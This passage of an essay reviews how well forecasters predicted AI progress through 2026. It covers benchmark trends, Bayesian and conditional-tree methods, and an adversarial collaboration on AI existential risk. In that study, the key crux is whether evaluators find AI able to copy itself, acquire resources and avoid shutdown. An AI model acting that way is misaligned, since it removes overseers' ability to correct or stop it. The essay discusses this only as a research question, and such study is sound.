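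Epoch AI found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. The best score in September 2024 was about 137. By November 2026 the slow trend would have brought it to 150, the fast trend to 167 and the average of the two to 158. The actual record, according to Epoch AI's newsletter that month, was 174, which is 16 points above the average.

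The gap is wider for quantities that double. Greenblatt (2025) calculated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that METR's time horizon had doubled about every 210 days historically and every 135 days in 2025. Over two years, the horizon grows 11-fold at the slower rate and 42-fold at the faster one. A doubling time halfway between the two gives 19-fold growth, less than half the growth at the faster rate.

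Forecasting a rate between the old trend and the new, faster one was sensible at the time. The acceleration could have faded, which would have proved wrong the people who extended the new trend, and hedging scores well when the evidence is thin. It became a mistake when the fast trend lasted and forecasters were slow to give it more weight.

Todd also hadn't appreciated that raising a benchmark score from 2% to 4% is as big a step as raising it from 10% to 20%. Scores can't keep doubling as they approach 100%, so it is easier to think in odds, the ratio of problems solved to problems failed. In this example the odds double every two months. The second row shows what someone would expect if they saw the score rise from 2% to 4% in the first two months and assumed it would keep rising by the same amount.

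| Months | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds double every two months | 2% | 8% | 25% | 57% | 84% | 95% |
| Straight line | 2% | 6% | 10% | 14% | 18% | 22% |

The best score on FrontierMath rose from 2% in late 2024 to 41% at the end of 2025 and 94% in September 2026, a path much like the one in the first row.

Todd also based his forecast about mathematics on the view that solving hard problems with known answers might be very different from having new ideas. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, made a similar mistake about forecasting. In 2025 he thought language models might be the wrong tool for it because they seemed poor at producing new insights. That August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in a forecasting contest, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026).

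### Forecasts that were too high

Other forecasts have overestimated AI progress. In December 2024 Elon Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks that as a miss, along with Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 and Dario Amodei's that AI would be writing 90% of code by then. Of the ledger's five settled forecasts, only Eliezer Yudkowsky's came true. In a bet with Paul Christiano, he forecast that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

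Five forecasts chosen for being attention-grabbing can't establish a success rate. The ledger also counts a forecast as wrong even if it was only a few months early. *2025 in AI predictions* includes a prediction by someone on X that a model would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, by the end of 2025. The best score by then was 37.2%, so the prediction failed. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for a model that could use tools. The forecaster was about 11 months early, which is within the range Todd suggests for company leaders.

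The biggest claims by AI company leaders are still unresolved. In January 2025 Amodei expected AI that was better than almost all humans at almost everything "by 2026 or 2027". In May 2025 he said AI could raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. American unemployment is still about 4%, so the increase did not happen within one year, the earliest date he gave. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on jobs or GDP by now.

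Some forecasters did not underestimate benchmark scores. In late 2024 and early 2025, 421 people answered a survey about the coming year. Most were early in their careers, and half expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median answers with the actual results.

| Measure at end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
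| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The FrontierMath result makes this group's forecasting look slightly better than it was. OpenAI announced a score of 24% while the survey was open, and *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that this already beat the median forecast of people who had answered before the announcement. Still, the group did much better on benchmarks than Todd's "almost everyone" suggests, and some of its forecasts were too high and others too low. Cotra, who came third, wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

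She made new forecasts in January 2026, and by early March she thought those for software engineering were far too conservative, as she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026).

### Would the ranking last?

The 18 months Todd reviewed happen to end during a surge in AI progress, and a reviewer in August 2025 would have reached a different verdict. Ryan Greenblatt had thought it plausible that AI would by then complete eight-hour software tasks half the time, but AI fell well short, and he judged progress only somewhat faster than before. A reviewer in early 2026 would have found progress running at two-thirds of the pace *AI 2027* predicted. If progress slows in 2027, the cautious forecasters will look more accurate again.

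The choice of questions also favours some forecasters. Todd scored the questions he had answered himself, which lean towards benchmarks and revenue, and both rose unusually fast. A list with more questions about robots, drug approvals or public opinion might have made the optimists look worse. One of LEAP's broadest questions can't help show whose forecasts were closest, because LEAP asked panellists what share of the panel would choose a "slow" or "rapid" scenario as closest to reality in 2030. People quoted the average answer for the rapid scenario, 23%, as a probability until critics pointed out the error and the institute corrected its report.

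The outcomes are also closely related. Most of the benchmark scores rose because the same few models improved, so ten underestimates may reflect a single mistake. In the 2022 tournament, for example, multiplying each group's probabilities for the four AI outcomes makes the results 65 times as likely under the specialists' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. That would be very strong evidence in the specialists' favor if the four outcomes were independent. If they all had one cause, the evidence would be about as strong as that from one typical question, a ratio of roughly three to one.

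There is good evidence that most people underestimated AI progress from 2022 to 2026, but only modest evidence about which group to trust next, and even less about which to trust for the longer run. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the early questions and how much risk they saw from AI, or anything else, by 2100.

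## How should one forecast when the outlooks disagree?

A forecaster who can't tell which outlook is right can give each one a weight and change the weights as evidence arrives, or work out what would follow under different conditions and combine the answers. She can also ask people on each side to say in advance what would change their minds. Each method breaks a broad dispute into smaller questions, some of which will have answers within a year or two.

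### Weighting the outlooks

Forecasters can use Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, to change the weight they give each outlook. They multiply each weight by the probability of what happened under that outlook, then rescale the results so that they add up to 100%.

All the numbers in this example are invented. A forecaster starts 2027 with equal confidence in the three outlooks. AI progress that year is at least twice as fast as in 2026, and the largest data centre under construction opens at least a year late.

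| | Techno-optimist | Singularity | Physical-realist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Probability it gave to the faster progress | 20% | 60% | 10% |
| Weight after the faster progress | 22% | 67% | 11% |
| Probability it gave to the late data centre | 30% | 40% | 80% |
| Weight after both | 16% | 63% | 21% |

The data centre's delay nearly doubles the physical realists' weight. The singularity outlook loses little weight, because its forecasters had also thought a delay quite likely.

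She can now use the weights on another question, such as whether US output per hour will grow by more than 4% a year from 2030 to 2035. Suppose techno-optimists give this a 10% chance, singularity forecasters 50% and physical realists 2%. With equal weights, her forecast was 21%. It is now:

0.16 × 10% + 0.63 × 50% + 0.21 × 2% ≈ 34%

She thinks growth will probably be ordinary but might be extraordinary, which is different from expecting moderately fast growth. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*. A weighted forecast doesn't need a middle ground, because it keeps the rival accounts separate.

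The update was large because the invented outlooks disagreed sharply about the pace of AI. Real outlooks overlap. Suppose 30% of physical realists agreed with singularity forecasters that AI would speed up its own development. Their outlook as a whole would then have given the faster progress this probability:

0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 60% = 25%

The faster progress would then favour the singularity outlook over the physical realists by 2.4 to one instead of six to one, raising its weight to 57% instead of 67%.

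When outlooks nearly agree, a result hardly changes the weights. If one outlook gives a 95% chance of a new benchmark record next year and another gives 90%, a new record favours the first by only 1.06 to one. It would take 43 independent results like this to favour it by ten to one.

The rescaling can also hide a failure that all the outlooks share. If one outlook gave an event a 4% chance and another gave it 2%, and the event happens, the first outlook's weight doubles relative to the second's, even though the event was unlikely under both. A careful forecaster therefore keeps some weight for "none of these" and raises it when every outlook does badly.

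### What a good record is worth

In the example, singularity forecasters got more weight in a productivity forecast because they had been right about AI progress. That makes sense only if the two forecasts depend on the same assumptions. Someone can understand training runs very well and know little about power plants or how hospitals buy software. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the specialists who came closest on AI benchmarks were much too optimistic about clean hydrogen and carbon capture.

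It is safer to keep separate weights for AI capability, the supply of power and chips, and the physical economy. If a forecaster thinks the evidence about AI progress and data centres should count only half as much for productivity, she can move her productivity weights half as far, which would make her forecast 27% instead of 34%. There is no formula for how far to move them.

Forecasters' track records also cover short periods. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) notes that most evidence on forecasting skill comes from geopolitical questions that resolve within two years. In one large competition, the average question stayed open for 214 days. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) warns that excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions.

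A record of extending a trend is especially hard to interpret, because anyone who does this will be right every year until the trend breaks. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out what a forecaster should conclude from an unbroken run if she starts with no idea how fragile the trend is. If it has lasted n years:

chance that it lasts m more years = (n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1)

A trend that has held for 20 years has a 68% chance of lasting another ten. The faster growth in Epoch AI's capabilities index began in September 2024 and has held for only about two years, so by the formula it has a 23% chance of lasting another ten.

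Knowing what drives a trend can help forecasters more than knowing its past record. The capacity of the largest data centre, for example, can't keep doubling every seven months until 2036, because it would then need more electricity than the world now uses.

### Working through the branches

A conditional forecast is an estimate of how likely an outcome is if something else happens first. The forecaster estimates the chance of each condition, then the chance of the outcome under each combination of conditions, and adds up the results, weighting each by how likely that combination is.

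This invented example uses the same productivity question and two conditions. The first is that AI takes over AI research by the end of 2028, meaning a leading company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers. The second is that grid delays persist, meaning new American power plants still typically wait more than four years for a connection in 2030. The forecaster gives the first condition a 40% chance. She gives the second an 80% chance if AI takes over research, because companies would then order more power, and a 60% chance if it doesn't.

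| Branch | Chance of this branch | Chance of fast productivity growth in it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over research, delays persist | 32% | 15% | 4.8% |
| AI takes over research, delays end | 8% | 30% | 2.4% |
| People still needed, delays persist | 36% | 2% | 0.7% |
| People still needed, delays end | 24% | 4% | 1.0% |
| Total | 100% | | 8.9% |

In the tree, news about whether AI takes over research would change the forecast most, raising it to 18% if it does and lowering it to 2.8% if it doesn't. News about grid delays would matter much less, with a forecast of 8.1% if they persist and 10.5% if they end.

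In this tree, grid delays halve the chance of fast growth whether or not AI takes over research. The overall figures understate this effect because delays are more common when AI takes over research, so news of a delay is also evidence that AI has taken over research. A government deciding whether to shorten the queue should compare branches in which only the delay differs.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, illustrates the same trap with an election. A bad economy may be more likely if the Democrats win, but perhaps only because the economy was already bad and that helped them win. To tell whether a Democratic win would itself harm the economy, a forecaster has to include the economy's earlier state in the tree.

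A tree can also show exactly where two people disagree. Suppose a singularity forecaster gives a 90% chance that AI will take over research, a physical realist gives 10%, and both accept the rest of the tree. Their forecasts for fast productivity growth are then 16% and 4%. By the end of 2028 they will know which branch they are on, and their forecasts for productivity growth will then match.

Opponents usually disagree about the rest of the tree too, and choosing good conditions takes work. The Forecasting Research Institute, for example, interviewed 24 people for a project that used conditional trees to generate questions about AI risk. Scoring the answers is also difficult. Only one branch happens, so three of the four estimates of productivity growth in this tree can never be tested.

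### An experiment in structured disagreement

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues at the institute ran one in April and May 2023 on whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation.

The research team recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on a private forum and held video calls in pairs, in which each person had to summarise the other's view. They and the research team came up with about 250 possible "cruxes", questions that might change someone's estimate of the risk. Nearly all of these had answers due by 2030. The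 team turned the most promising ones into forecasting questions.

The two groups barely changed their estimates. The median sceptic's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them cited how governments and the public were responding to AI rather than the sceptics' arguments. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each group could summarise the other's best arguments well.

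The strongest crux was whether METR or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The answers of two participants, whom the report calls Blake and Yael, show that even this question would settle little.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate in 2023 | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.2% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
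| If they don't | 0.2% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Such a finding would widen the gap between the two. The question counts as a crux mainly because Yael would worry less if evaluators found nothing. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the gap to shrink by about one percentage point, given how likely the pair thought each answer was.

Some well-known questions would have done little to resolve the disagreement. Learning whether the American economy would grow by more than 4% a year from 2023 to 2030 would not have changed the median estimate in either group. Another question was whether AI would solve new mathematical problems by 2030. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%, but neither group expected the answer to change its view of the risk much. The proofs of 2026 would therefore probably have done little to settle the argument.

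For both groups, the most informative question that would be resolved by 2030 was whether people on their own side would change their minds. That may be reasonable, since a trusted colleague changing their mind suggests that strong new evidence has appeared. But it also means that each side was waiting for its own experts to change their minds.

The two groups agreed more than their headline estimates suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, but they disagreed about what would follow and how soon. The median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. The sceptics generally expected the world to change slowly, while the concerned group reasoned from what happened to less intelligent species after humans arrived.

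This study involved 22 people chosen because they disagreed strongly, so it doesn't show that such exchanges always fail. They were also forecasting unusually far ahead, to 2100, and evidence from 2023 to 2030 covers only about a tenth of that period. Evidence from now until 2030 will cover about 40% of the decade to 2036, so people who disagree about that decade should be able to find better cruxes.

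### Common ground between *AI 2027* and its critics

In July 2025, writers from two rival camps looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years at a two-day workshop hosted by CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University. They were surprised to find none. That November, Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the *AI 2027* writers set out 11 points of agreement in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

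The forecasts depend on a definition of "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt and work with others at least as well as the best people. Both sides agreed that:

- AI will be more or less a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and will spread through the economy gradually.
- If developers build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, events will not be normal at all.
- AI could outscore the best humans on nearly every existing benchmark by 2027 or 2028.
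- At the end of 2029, AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably.
- AI will matter at least as much as the internet.

They also agreed on policy. Nobody knows how to make AI reliably follow human intentions, so AI should not control critical systems. Developers should accept independent audits, and governments need more technical expertise of their own. They generally welcomed the spread of AI through the economy, but thought rapid AI self-improvement in secret would be dangerous.

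Both camps expect AI to keep improving on benchmarks, so new records can't show which camp is right. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to beat people on programming tests and still be unable to replace programmers.

In 2025, both sides thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029 and that the world would look much the same in early 2029. For the *AI 2027* writers this was a close call, since their median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035. The AI Futures Project now thinks that AI could well be able to do all white-collar work before 2028, so the two sides have the near-term disagreement that they couldn't find in 2025. If people are still doing most office work in early 2029, that will be evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

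The two men also accept that their view will have failed if developers build and deploy strong AGI within the decade. They have written that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, the loop in which AI builds better AI. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* treats that loop as the centre of the dispute and predicts it within two to ten years.

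The two camps would still have to agree on what counts as recursive self-improvement. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, which could be the start of a runaway or a one-off gain from a useful tool. They could settle this in advance by choosing a pace for 2028 that would count as a runaway. *AI 2027* could also name a result that would count against it, such as AI doing most of the research at a leading company for a year without progress getting any faster. The two camps say they are working together on measurements that would distinguish between the futures they predict.

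### AI systems as forecasters

A tree with ten yes-or-no conditions has 1,024 branches, which no panel of experts would have the patience to fill in. Alexander points out that for an AI forecaster, the extra branches only mean a larger computing bill. De Neufville says an AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week.

AI systems are now about as accurate as skilled people at forecasting ordinary questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the scores of several systems were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters. AI had matched superforecasters in May on questions about data series, such as economic statistics, where looking up past figures is especially useful. By July, a system from Cassi AI also ranked above them on questions from prediction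 markets and forecasting sites, which often require judgement about one-off events.

*Not So Fast*, published by Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, rightly objects that the human answers still date from 2024. Another weakness is that entrants see the market's own forecast on the market questions. By August, 442 entrants had done worse than that forecast and none had clearly beaten it, according to Dominus (2026), so a system could have ranked highly by staying close to the market.

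A contest at the forecasting site Metaculus avoids the first objection, because people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. Adding more systems to the AI team didn't help, and a team of all 274 lost by 12 points.

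AI still does worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The Forecasting Research Institute found a significant gap about a year ago. The experts Alexander spoke to think AI is still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions and expect it to improve gradually. The institute is also testing whether AI can judge causes, using *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building a civilisation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which they can't do with a national economy.

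AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, they and leading human forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it solved one in September.

Long-range skill is the hardest to test. A ten-year forecast made today can't be scored until 2036, when the system that made it will be long out of date. Researchers can't test today's AI on ten-year questions from 2016 either, because its training data includes the outcomes. For now, AI's main use in forecasting the decade is to fill in large trees and keep them up to date, while people check the conditional estimates that matter most.
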